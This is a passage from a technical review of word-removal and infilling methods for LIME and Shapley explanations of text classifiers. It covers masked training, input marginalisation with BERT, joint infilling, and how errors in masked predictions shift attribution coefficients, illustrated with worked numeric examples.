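where $T$ is a complete text. A stand-in that moves the average probability therefore can't be reproducing the expectation.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) uses a similar test but compares how often the model chooses each class. This comparison can show bias in a model that behaves correctly. If 60% of texts are positive and every word is masked, an ideal model outputs a 0.60 probability of "positive" each time, so it always chooses "positive". The class frequencies change from 60/40 to 100/0, and the model's bias, measured as a KL divergence, is 0.51 when it should be zero.

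Hase and colleagues also compared removal methods by training ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (film-review sentiment). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy least, beating the third-best method by up to 5.5 points. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking.

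Averaging over replacements from a language model often scored more than ten points below the best method, but the comparison was unequal. According to the paper's supplement, the other methods used a majority vote over ten random masks per text, while averaging used only one mask to save time. Ten masks together leave most words visible at least once, which should raise accuracy, so the result is weak evidence against averaging.

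### Why masked training produces the average

A model can learn to treat the token as "unknown" if training replaces words with it at random. Consider a network $g$ that receives the masked text $X$ and tries to predict $f(T)$, the original model's output for the complete text. Training minimizes

$$E\left[(f(T) - g(X))^2\right].$$

Let $a(X) = E[f(T)\mid X]$ be the average output over all complete texts that could have produced $X$. Adding and subtracting $a(X)$ inside the square gives

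$$E\left[(f(T)-g(X))^2\right] = E\left[(f(T)-a(X))^2\right] + E\left[(a(X)-g(X))^2\right].$$

The cross term is zero because, once $X$ is known, $a(X)-g(X)$ is fixed and $f(T)-a(X)$ averages to zero. Only the last term contains $g$, so the loss is smallest when $g(X) = a(X)$.

It remains to show that $a(X)$ is the expectation over replacements. By Bayes' rule, for any complete text $t$ that agrees with the kept words,

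$$P(T=t\mid X) = \frac{P(T=t)\,P(S\mid T=t)}{\sum_{t'}P(T=t')\,P(S\mid T=t')},$$

where the sum covers all texts that agree with the kept words. If masks are drawn independently of the text, $P(S\mid T=t)$ is the same for all of them and cancels. What is left is the probability of $t$ given the kept words, so $a(X)$ is the expectation over replacements.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) uses this squared-error loss to train a substitute model on tabular data.

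The choice of which words to mask during training must not depend on the words themselves. In "___ bad overall", "not" had a probability of 0.6 and the expectation was 0.54. Suppose the training procedure masks "not" 90% of the time and each of the other two possible fillers 30% of the time. The probability that the masked word is "not" then rises to 0.82, and the network learns to output 0.71 instead of 0.54.

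Default LIME breaks the condition slightly because it removes all occurrences of a repeated word together, so the pattern of gaps can reveal that several of them held the same word. Drawing training masks position by position avoids this. The masks can depend on the length of the text without breaking the condition, since the fixed tokens leave the length visible.

The token must also differ from every real word, or the network can't tell which words are missing. Nguyen and colleagues make this a condition for their method, which trains on correct answers instead of another model's outputs. Deleting words doesn't meet this condition, because "Bad overall" could be a complete text or could have lost a word at the beginning, middle or end. A network trained on shortened texts would average over these possibilities, in proportions that depend on how often the training procedure removes words.

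### Probabilities, scores and labels

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Suppose $f_y(T)$ is the original model's probability for class $y$, and $g$ also outputs probabilities. For a given masked text, the average cross-entropy is

$$-\sum_y a_y(X)\log g_y(X), \qquad a_y(X) = E[f_y(T)\mid X].$$

This equals the entropy of $a$ plus the KL divergence from $a$ to $g$, which is zero only if $a$ and $g$ are identical. The loss is therefore again smallest when $g$ equals the expectation over replacements. *FW-Shapley* (2025) trains with the KL divergence between $f$ and $g$, which is minimized by the same $g$, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes training with either squared error or KL divergence.

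The network's estimate still depends on which quantity is averaged. If the network is trained with squared error to predict the classifier's total score, it converges to the average score. In the logistic example, the average score is 1, which converts to a probability of 0.73, while the average probability is 0.55. Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence has the same effect when there are two classes.

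Training on correct labels instead of $f$'s outputs changes the target to the probability of each label given the kept words. This equals the average of the model's predictions if its probabilities are exactly right on complete texts, but real classifiers are often overconfident. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.95 whatever word fills a gap, but only 80% of the resulting texts are positive. Training on labels pushes the masked prediction towards 0.80, so masking the word seems to lower the output by 0.15 even though no replacement changes it. Training on the classifier's outputs gives 0.95 and shows no effect.

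### Retraining the model or training a surrogate

An analyst can include masked texts when training the classifier, or leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the classifier's outputs from masked texts. Covert and colleagues treat these as separate ways to remove features.

Retraining produces a different classifier. If an organization deploys the retrained version, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar intend, LIME can explain it directly. But if the original stays in use, an explanation of the retrained version may not apply to the original, even if the two are equally accurate.

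A surrogate keeps the original classifier but adds its own error, which can't be determined from the training loss alone. In "___ bad overall", the classifier's output varies so much with the missing word that even a perfect surrogate has an expected squared error of 0.144. A poor surrogate that outputs 0.20 has an error of 0.260, and only the difference, 0.116, comes from its distance from the correct average. For real texts the minimum possible error is unknown, so the loss can be used to rank surrogates but not to tell whether the best one is good.

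Sridhar and colleagues propose a much smaller correction called MCal, which leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a learned linear transformation to its output scores for masked inputs. With two classes, the transformation has six parameters. They tested MCal with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical questions, replacing up to 90% of the words with a placeholder string. They also tested it on images and tables. They report that MCal often reduced their measure of bias more than retraining did.

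MCal, however, learns to predict which class the classifier chose for the complete input, not the average probability. For "___ bad overall", the classifier chooses "positive" only when the missing word is "not", so the ideal output would be 0.60 instead of the average, 0.54. MCal also applies the same correction to two masked texts with the same scores and number of missing words, even if different words would fit their gaps. Sridhar and colleagues show the improvement in LIME and SHAP explanations for brain scans, not text.

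### Comparisons on tabular data

Researchers have compared estimators of the conditional expectation most thoroughly on tabular data, where simulations can provide the correct answer. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that sample the missing features with regressions that predict the average output directly. If the analyst could specify the data's distribution almost correctly, sampling from it gave the most accurate results. Otherwise, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a flexible generative model or a regression of a similar form to the model being explained. Regressions took longer to train but then produced explanations faster.

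Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, added TabPFN to the comparison. This is a transformer pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which makes predictions for a new table by reading its rows as context, with no further training. They used it in three main ways:

- "Separate" gives TabPFN only the known features, with a new context for each set.
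- "Direct" gives it the complete table as context and marks features as missing only in the case to be predicted.
- "Augmented" also marks features as missing in the context, so TabPFN sees examples of the pattern.

The next table gives the average squared difference between the original model's prediction and the estimated expectation on five tabular datasets. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimator would not score zero. All three TabPFN rows use the same version and one prediction per case.

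| Estimator | Abalone, numerical | Abalone, mixed | Diabetes | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling as if features were independent | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Generative model (VAEAC) | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| TabPFN, separate | 1.138 | 1.144 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| TabPFN, augmented | 1.204 | 1.246 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.032 |
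| TabPFN, direct | 5.960 | 6.100 | 0.404 | 0.237 | 0.072 |

Across all its variants, separate TabPFN had the best scores on the first three datasets. It was only slightly worse than the tree-based methods on Adult, but on Wine its error was 83% higher than that of the random forests. Olsen and Christensen describe it as only slightly worse on both. The random forests had the advantage of being the same kind of model as the one being explained.

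The failure of the direct approach is more relevant to text. On three of the five datasets, it did worse than ignoring all relationships between features. TabPFN can handle missing values, but Olsen and Christensen suspect that its pretraining contained few tables with whole columns missing. Including such patterns in the context removed most of the error. A model with a built-in symbol for "missing" therefore also needs examples of the patterns in which values will be missing.

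The best approach for tables is impractical for text because it would require a separate regression for every set of kept words, so a single network has to cover all the masks. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) trains such a network for tabular data.

### Masked training for text

Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of each text, with the same label, to its training batch. The copy keeps 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Compared with ordinary training, this made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked SNLI texts and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and by 1.5 points at most.

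Masked training changed the explanations' scores considerably. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 52 points on average and the masked-trained model's by 36. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easy to find words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme. But masked training may also have taught the model to predict from the words that remain. The comparison can't separate the two effects because it involves two different models.

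The masks used in training don't suit LIME very well. At LIME's default bandwidth, about 82% of the total weight in a long text goes to masked texts that keep more than half the words. Training covered only the complete text and texts with half the words or fewer, so the model has to interpolate for the masked texts that carry most of the weight.

The training procedure of Madsen, Reddy and Chandar matches LIME more closely. They leave half of each batch unmasked and draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text in the other half, which is almost exactly how LIME chooses the number of words to remove. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts, although training took roughly twice as many epochs and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks. With every token masked, the model matched the majority-class baseline. Masked texts consistently passed a statistical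 test for being in-distribution, based on the model's internal representations, only after this training, though passing can't prove that they are in-distribution.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build masking into pretraining. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore tokens masked at rates from 0% to 100%. To measure a word's importance, they replace it with the mask token and record the change in an output token's score. Because the model trains with cross-entropy on random masks, its probability for the output token should approach the average over possible replacements. This argument describes the ideal result of training and doesn't show how close Steerling-8B comes to it. On benchmarks, the model scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times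 as much computation.

Autoregressive models don't get this training by default. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest masking random input tokens during next-token prediction training, possibly as an extra training stage for an existing model. They also suggest telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some of the text may be redacted. Prompting needs no retraining, but the proof above doesn't cover it, so an analyst would have to check the masked predictions against averages over real replacement words.

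## Averaging over likely replacement words

When one word is missing, the expectation over replacements is a sum that an analyst can compute with a masked language model, without retraining the classifier or training a surrogate. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) used this sum to score words one at a time. LIME needs the same kind of average for texts with many missing words, where it is much harder to compute.

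### Input marginalisation step by step

To score one word, Kim and colleagues replace it with the mask token and run BERT, which returns a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary. They then put each token into the gap and run the classifier on the completed text. Only BERT receives the mask token, so the classifier never processes a token that wasn't in its training data. They multiply each prediction by the token's probability and add up the products to get the expected prediction over replacements, written $m$ here.

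If $f$ is the prediction for the original text, the word's score is the difference in log-odds:

$$\log_2\frac{f}{1-f} - \log_2\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

A score of 1 means that hiding the word halves the odds of the predicted class.

For example, suppose "bad" is missing from "Not bad overall" and BERT predicts four plausible replacements. The numbers are invented, except for the 0.85 that the classifier gave the original review.

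| Candidate for "not ___ overall" | Probability | Classifier's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| great | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| terrible | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |

The products add up to 0.515. The log-odds are 2.50 for the original and 0.09 for the average, so "bad" gets a score of 2.42. The original word is one of the candidates and contributes most of the average.

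A candidate word can change the classifier's prediction a lot but barely affect the average if it is unlikely in that position. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma with a padding token, and the probability of "positive" fell from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

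The scores also depend on the language model. Kim and colleagues trained BERT to predict words in film reviews for two more epochs, without changing the classifier. In their examples, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, presumably because the retrained BERT gave those words higher probabilities.

### Sampling the candidates

Harbecke and Alt (2020) estimate the same average in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* by drawing 100 replacements from BERT for each word. Their score is the plain difference in probability, $f - m$, which is 0.335 for "bad" in the example.

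A probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with 100 draws the standard error of the average is at most 0.05. In the example it is 0.036, about a tenth of the score. The sampled average is unbiased, but converting it to log-odds introduces bias because log-odds are a nonlinear function of probability. Sampling therefore suits Harbecke and Alt's score better than Kim and colleagues'.

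Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation as a measure of how much the prediction depends on the word in that position. In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which their classifier correctly labelled negative, BERT's replacements for "forced" included "cold" and "warm". The probability of "negative" was close to 1 with "cold" and 0.0007 with "warm". An average between these values describes neither case, but the standard deviation shows that the predictions are split.

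### Leaving out unlikely candidates

The full sum takes 30,522 classifier calls per word. Kim and colleagues reduced this number by keeping only candidates with a probability above 0.00001, then divided the sum by those candidates' total probability. They compared the resulting scores with those from the full sum, and also tried keeping a fixed number of candidates.

| Candidates kept | Average number | Correlation with full scores |
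|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| 1,000 most likely | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| 100 most likely | 100 | 0.9823 |

A cut-off that kept 33 candidates on average did better than always keeping 100. The cut-off keeps many words where BERT's prediction is uncertain and few where one word is nearly certain.

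The largest possible error is easy to derive. Let $r$ be the total probability of the discarded candidates, $A$ the average prediction over the kept ones after renormalisation (dividing by their total probability), and $B$ the average over the discarded ones. The full average is $m = (1-r)A + rB$, so

$$A - m = r(A-B), \qquad |A-m| \le r .$$

The last step holds because $A$ and $B$ both lie between 0 and 1. Truncation causes little error if the discarded words would have produced predictions similar to those from the kept words. Without renormalisation (dividing by $1-r$), the estimate would be $(1-r)A$, which is too low by $rB$. If $A$ and $B$ are both 0.90 and $r$ is 0.19, the renormalised estimate is exactly right and the unnormalised one is about 0.73. Kim and colleagues' formula includes the division, but their printed pseudocode leaves it out.

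A cut-off of 0.00001 discards a total probability of at most about 0.05 on average, so the average error is also at most about 0.05. This limit follows from the counts in the table. On average, 2,395 words lie between the two lowest cut-offs, with a combined probability of at most 0.024, and the 27,336 words below the lowest cut-off have a combined probability of at most 0.027. Without these counts, the limit would be 0.3, because 30,000 words could each have a probability just below 0.00001.

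*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the ten most likely candidates. On average, these account for 81% of the probability for film reviews (SST-2), 90% for sentence pairs from a logical inference test (e-SNLI) and 92% for reading-comprehension passages (MultiRC). With renormalisation, the average error in $m$ is at most 0.19, 0.10 and 0.08 respectively. The actual errors are probably much smaller. For example, if the average prediction for the discarded words differs from that for the kept words by 0.2, the errors are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.016.

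Pham and colleagues checked the shortcut on film reviews by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring the area under the classifier's probability curve as the probability fell. The area was 0.478 with the original cut-off and 0.473 with ten candidates. When BERT replaced the words instead, the areas were 0.482 and 0.492. These differences are far below 0.19, but they are between averages over a whole dataset, not errors in $m$.

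Individual explanations changed more. The average correlation between the two versions' scores was 0.72, which Pham and colleagues call fairly high. In one review, the score of "emotionally" rose from 0.40 to 4.08. Log-odds magnify errors in probabilities near 0 and 1, so an estimate of 0.90 instead of 0.98 changes a score by 2.4. Ten candidates may be enough to compare methods over a dataset, but they are a poor basis for explaining one prediction to a user.

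### Filling several gaps

A typical LIME mask removes about half of a text's words. With 791 candidates per gap, two gaps have about 626,000 possible fillings and ten have about $10^{29}$. The analyst therefore has to sample complete fillings whose words fit together.

BERT predicts each gap separately. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, point out that multiplying these predictions treats the missing words as independent given the visible ones, which is clearly false for language. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, illustrate this with a prompt whose two-word answer is either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars". If the two titles are equally likely, each of the four words has probability one half in its position. Filling the gaps independently then produces "Harry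 Wars" a quarter of the time and "Star Potter" another quarter, even though every separate prediction is correct. In their test with a real language model, "Harry Wars" was the most likely pair.

In sentiment analysis, a wrong pair can be perfectly good English with the opposite meaning. Suppose that "The film was ___ ___" has only three likely endings:

| Ending | Probability | Classifier's output |
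|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| very good | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| very bad | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The correct average is 0.67. The separate predictions are 0.40 for "not" and 0.60 for "very" in the first gap, and 0.65 for "bad" and 0.35 for "good" in the second. If the classifier outputs 0.10 for "not good", the common ways of filling the gaps give these results:

| Method | Words used | Prediction |
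|---|---|---|
| Fill the gaps independently and average | All four combinations | 0.44 |
| Fill them in sequence and average | The three likely endings | 0.67 |
| Take the most likely word for each gap separately | very bad | 0.05 |
| Take the most likely word, left to right | very good | 0.95 |
| Take the most likely word, right to left | not bad | 0.80 |

Filling in sequence uses the chain rule of probability,

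$$p(w_1,w_2) = p(w_1)\,p(w_2\mid w_1).$$

The analyst draws a replacement for the first missing word, puts it into the text and runs BERT again to draw the second. Kim and colleagues propose this factorisation for scoring two or more words together. LIME needs many BERT calls with this method, because every missing word needs its own call. For a text of 50 distinct words, 5,000 masks contain about 127,500 gaps, so drawing one filling per mask takes that many calls.

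Pham and colleagues avoid most of this computation by filling each gap in their version of LIME with BERT's most likely word. They found that filling the gaps one at a time or all at once gave similar results. They justify using only the most likely word by noting that its average probability is at least 0.81. But that figure covers only cases where one word was missing and BERT guessed it correctly, which happened for 49% of the words in film reviews. Across all words in those reviews, the top ten candidates together account for 81% of the probability, so the top one must account for less.

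The shortcut is less accurate when there are several gaps. Even if the top word had a probability of 0.8 in each of ten independent gaps, the text with the top word in every gap would have a probability of only $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. By the same argument as for truncation, the model's prediction for that text could differ from the correct average by as much as 0.89.

Independent filling works worst when the missing words are next to each other. Torroba Hennigen and Kim used perplexity to measure how well different joint distributions predicted pairs of missing words in image captions. A perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely words. For pairs in random positions, multiplying BERT's separate predictions gave a perplexity of 19.0, and the best joint distribution they could construct gave 12.7. For adjacent pairs, the figures were 74.7 and 21.6. Constructing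 the better joint distribution takes about 28,000 BERT runs per pair, which is too many for LIME.

### Predictions that contradict each other

Filling in the masked words one at a time gives the correct average only if the model's predictions are consistent with a single joint distribution. Otherwise the result depends on the order in which the words are filled in. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a small example with two words that can each be "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives the second word a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and the first word a 0.9 probability of being "yes" if the second is. The probability of "yes yes" is then 0.81 if we start from the second word. If the same model gives the first word a 0.1 probability of being "yes", and the second word a 0.1 probability of being "yes" if the first is, the probability of the same pair is 0.01 when we start from the first word.

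Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain how such contradictions can arise by counting. A joint distribution over texts of $L$ words from a vocabulary of size $V$ has $V^L - 1$ free numbers. A masked language model that predicts one word from all the others can specify

$$L\,(V^L - V^{L-1})$$

numbers, which is far more. For two words and a vocabulary of two, the joint distribution has 3 free numbers and the model supplies 4. The four can agree with one distribution only if they satisfy an equation, and nothing in the model's structure enforces it. A left-to-right language model specifies exactly $V^L - 1$ numbers, so it always defines a joint distribution, though not necessarily an accurate one.

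For two alternatives $a, a'$ in the first position and $b, b'$ in the second, the equation is

$$\frac{p(b\mid a)/p(b'\mid a)}{p(b\mid a')/p(b'\mid a')} = \frac{p(a\mid b)/p(a'\mid b)}{p(a\mid b')/p(a'\mid b')} .$$

Both sides equal the same ratio of joint probabilities. Young and colleagues tested this equality on RoBERTa with 7,431 sets of four phrases, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" in the same sentence. They calculated one prediction from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's own. The average difference in log-probability was about 0.8, so one value was typically more than twice the other.

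Newer models have the same problem. In *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, Yao (2026) studied LLaDA-2.1-mini, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps in any order. For 1,000 fixed passages of 128 tokens, changing only the order shifted the average log-probability by up to 0.49 per token, a factor of 1.6 in probability. The lowest value came from an order that began with the least predictable tokens, so ordinary orders may differ less. Yao didn't measure the effect on a classifier's average prediction, which could also be much smaller. An analyst could measure it by filling the same masked texts in several orders and comparing the classifier's average predictions.

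### Diffusion models and large language models

Diffusion language models are a natural choice for filling the gaps LIME leaves, because they train on texts with any share of the tokens missing. But they predict each gap separately. *DAPD* (2026) notes that they are trained only to predict individual positions, which does not determine the joint distribution. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) shows how predictions that are each correct on their own can combine into "I likes tennis", and how an earlier LLaDA model could produce "brain brain" by choosing the same likely word for neighbouring gaps.

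Users of these models often avoid such errors by generating one token at a time or by setting the temperature very low, so that the model almost always chooses its most likely words. Only the first method suits an average over replacements. At a low temperature, the model would complete the film review the same way nearly every time, and the average would be close to 0.95 or 0.80 instead of 0.67.

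Other methods aim to fill several gaps at once without mismatched words. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes methods that pair a diffusion model with a left-to-right model to account for dependence between words. The paper's own method predicts which gaps depend least on each other and fills those together. This could reduce the computation LIME needs, because distant gaps often have little influence on each other.

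Kawamura and colleagues instead put a blend of the likely words into each unfilled gap before the model predicts again. On 70 short prompts, this moved the model's predictions towards combinations that fit together. But a model also scores well on their measure if it settles on one coherent answer. That is fine for generating text, but estimating an expectation requires "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" in the right proportions.

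*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to fill all the gaps in a masked text together, which avoids most mismatched pairs. Each explanation needs only one call to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produces 20 masked texts with their gaps filled and leaves the other words unchanged.

However, the prompt tells the language model to preserve the predicted class in half of the texts and to push the prediction towards another class in the rest, so the fillings are not sampled from the distribution of likely replacements. In the film example, endings that keep the review positive have an average prediction of 0.87, and the negative ending has a prediction of 0.05. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 0.46 instead of 0.67.

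The instructions may also influence which words look important. Mihaila and colleagues prefer to mask words they already expect to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and forbid synonyms for them when the aim is to change the class. The regression then finds that the prediction changes when those words are missing, partly because the instructions were written to produce that change. With only 20 texts, the regression for a 20-word sentence also has as many coefficients as observations. The better agreement the paper reports with the words that human readers mark as important is therefore not evidence that the method estimates the expected prediction well.

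### Predictable words

Even a perfect average has a consequence that Pham and colleagues regard as a serious flaw. Let $p$ be the probability that the language model gives the original word, and let $B$ now be the average prediction over all the other candidates. Then $m = pf + (1-p)B$, and the word's score in probability terms is

$$f - m = (1-p)(f-B).$$

Since $f$ and $B$ lie between 0 and 1, the score can't exceed $1-p$ in absolute value. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the score for "hot" is at most 0.0003 in absolute value. This limit holds even for a classifier that only checks whether "hot" is present.

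Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of a classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the score of "hot" stayed near zero each time. Words like "hot" that BERT guesses correctly are common. Its first guess was the original word for 49% of the words in film reviews, 59% in the inference task and 65% in the reading-comprehension passages. In those cases it gave the original word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, which would limit a word's score to a maximum of 0.14 to 0.19.

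The limit of $1-p$ applies directly to Harbecke and Alt's score, but not to the log-odds that Kim and colleagues and Pham and colleagues use. Since $m$ is at least $pf$, the log-odds score is at most

$$\log_2\frac{1-pf}{p\,(1-f)} .$$

This is small only if $1-p$ is small compared with $1-f$. For "hot", the maximum is 0.02 when the classifier's output is 0.98, but 0.81 when the output is 0.9996, as in one of Pham and colleagues' examples. At 0.9999 it is 2.0, and it grows without limit as the output approaches 1. A predictable word can therefore get a substantial log-odds score if the classifier is extremely confident and the unlikely replacements change its prediction.

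One possible remedy is to leave the original word out of the average. The score then becomes $f - B$, which is the old score divided by $1-p$. For "hot", this multiplies the score by more than 3,000, but the result depends entirely on words such as "compressed", to which BERT gives a probability of 0.0001. Pham and colleagues reject this remedy because it would bring back the unnatural texts the method is meant to avoid. Hiding the whole phrase "hot air balloons" is more promising, because BERT then cannot use any of the three words to predict the others.

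### Two meanings of importance

The reply to this objection is that a predictable word deserves a low score. Anyone who reads "a group of people prepare ___ air balloons" already knows the missing word, so "hot" adds almost no information. Harbecke and Alt describe their score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. Pham and colleagues instead ask how much the classifier's output depends on the word itself. A classifier can depend entirely on "hot" even when the rest of the sentence makes the word redundant.

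Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the same choice for Shapley values on tabular data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. A conditional average, like the expectation over replacements, fills in missing features using their relationship with the known ones, while an interventional average draws the missing features without regard to the known ones.

The interventional and conditional averages each did better in one of Chen and colleagues' two experiments. In the first, they took a model that predicts loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug so that the responses depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it shared the credit among correlated genes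 instead of giving it only to those the model used. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interventional average is better for most explanations of a model, and the conditional average is better for learning about the world from data.

By that reasoning, someone who wants to know which words a classifier relies on has good reason to prefer Pham and colleagues' question. But the interventional average is hard to apply to text. For a single gap, it means drawing words by their overall frequency, whatever the sentence. Kim and colleagues tried this and judged the explanations misleading, although they only inspected examples. Drawing words this way also puts words like "the" and "of" in front of "air balloons", so the classifier again receives inputs unlike those it learned from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports the same disagreement among researchers who work with tables. Some object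 that the conditional average confuses association with causation, and others object that the interventional average tests a model on cases that never occur.

When several words are masked, the conditional average can also give a word more credit than the classifier's use of it justifies. Suppose a classifier checks only for "balloons". If only "hot" is masked, every replacement gives the same prediction, so the score for "hot" is exactly zero. If "balloons" is masked and "hot air" remains, BERT restores "balloons" with probability 0.96. Suppose that probability falls to 0.50 when "hot" is masked too. Keeping "hot" then raises the expected prediction from 0.50 to 0.96, and LIME would give it a positive coefficient even though the classifier ignores it.

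## How errors in masked predictions reach the explanation

Truncated sums, mismatched fillings and tokens the model never learned all affect LIME in the same way: the regression receives a prediction that differs from the one the analyst wanted. Let $v(S)$ be the wanted prediction for a text with the words in $S$ removed, and $e(S)$ the error, so that LIME fits its line to $v(S)+e(S)$. LIME's coefficients are linear in the predictions, which gives

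$$\beta^{v+e} = \beta^{v} + \beta^{e}.$$

The second term is the explanation LIME would give if the error were the model. Linearity is also one of the axioms Mayer and Wüthrich list for Shapley values, so Shapley values split in the same way.

In "Not bad overall", refilling the gap instead of deleting the word raised the prediction for "bad overall" by 0.34. For a model that outputs 1 for "bad overall" and 0 for every other text, LIME's coefficients at the default bandwidth are −0.18 for "not" and 0.59 each for "bad" and "overall". Multiplying these by 0.34 gives the changes in the explanation's coefficients, which are −0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. These changes put "bad" ahead of "not".

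### Which errors cancel

If every masked prediction is too low by the same amount, only the intercept changes, as Mardaoui and Garreau showed for constant models.

A classifier may also drift as a text gets emptier, whatever the missing words mean. Suppose its output falls by 0.01 for each word removed from a text of 30 distinct words, a total drop of 0.3. With $z_j$ equal to 1 when word $j$ is present, the error is

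$$e(S) = -0.01\,|S| = -0.3 + 0.01\sum_{j} z_j .$$

The intercept falls by 0.3 and every coefficient rises by 0.01. If the drift isn't linear, the coefficients still all rise equally, because LIME's random masking treats all words alike. The next table gives the changes for several errors in a 30-word text.

| Error in the masked predictions | Change in LIME, large bandwidth | Change in Shapley values |
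|---|---|---|
| −0.1 for every masked text | None | +0.003 for every word |
| −0.01 for each removed word | +0.01 for every word | +0.01 for every word |
| −0.3 when more than half the words are missing | +0.015 for every word | +0.01 for every word |
| −0.1 when one particular word is missing | +0.1 for that word | +0.1 for that word |
| −0.1 when two particular words are both missing | +0.05 for each of the two | +0.05 for each of the two |

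At the default bandwidth, LIME's values of 0.015 and 0.05 fall to 0.014 and about 0.04. The first row differs between the methods because Shapley values, unlike LIME's random draw, include the complete text, which has no error because no words are masked.

A simple identity shows which errors can reorder two words. Subtracting one coefficient from another in Mardaoui and Garreau's exact solution gives

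$$\beta_j - \beta_k = E_\pi[f(X)\mid j\notin S,\ k\in S] - E_\pi[f(X)\mid k\notin S,\ j\in S],$$

where $E_\pi$ is an average that uses LIME's weights. Texts that contain both words, or neither, drop out. The identity holds at any bandwidth and for any text length. An error that depends only on the number of removed words has the same average on both sides, so it can't change the gap. To change the order of $j$ and $k$, an error has to differ, on average, between texts that have lost $k$ and texts that have lost $j$.

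Shifting all coefficients equally preserves the order of the signed coefficients, but it can change LIME's list, which ranks words by absolute value. For example, a shift of 0.01 changes coefficients of 0.045 and −0.050 to 0.055 and −0.040, so the two words swap places.

### The worst case

Suppose no masked prediction is off by more than $\epsilon$. In the large-bandwidth formula, a coefficient is 3 times one average of the predictions minus 3 times another. The errors shift each average by at most $\epsilon$, so they shift the coefficient by at most $3\epsilon + 3\epsilon = 6\epsilon$.

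No error reaches that bound, because the two averages share many texts. To reach $6\epsilon$, the error would have to be $+\epsilon$ whenever word $j$ stays and average $-\epsilon$ over texts that keep some other word, which is impossible because two thirds of those texts also keep $j$.

If each masked prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, a LIME coefficient can change by up to $2\epsilon$. The coefficient of word $j$ is a weighted sum of masked predictions, and in the exact large-bandwidth solution the weights are positive for texts that contain $j$ and negative for texts that lack it. The positive weights sum to 1, because a model that outputs 1 when $j$ is present and 0 otherwise gets a coefficient of 1. All the weights together sum to 0, because a constant model gets a coefficient of 0. The negative weights therefore sum to −1, so the largest possible change is $\epsilon + \epsilon$.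 An error of $+\epsilon$ when $j$ is present and $-\epsilon$ when it is masked produces this change. The same argument works at the default bandwidth for texts with a dozen or more distinct words.

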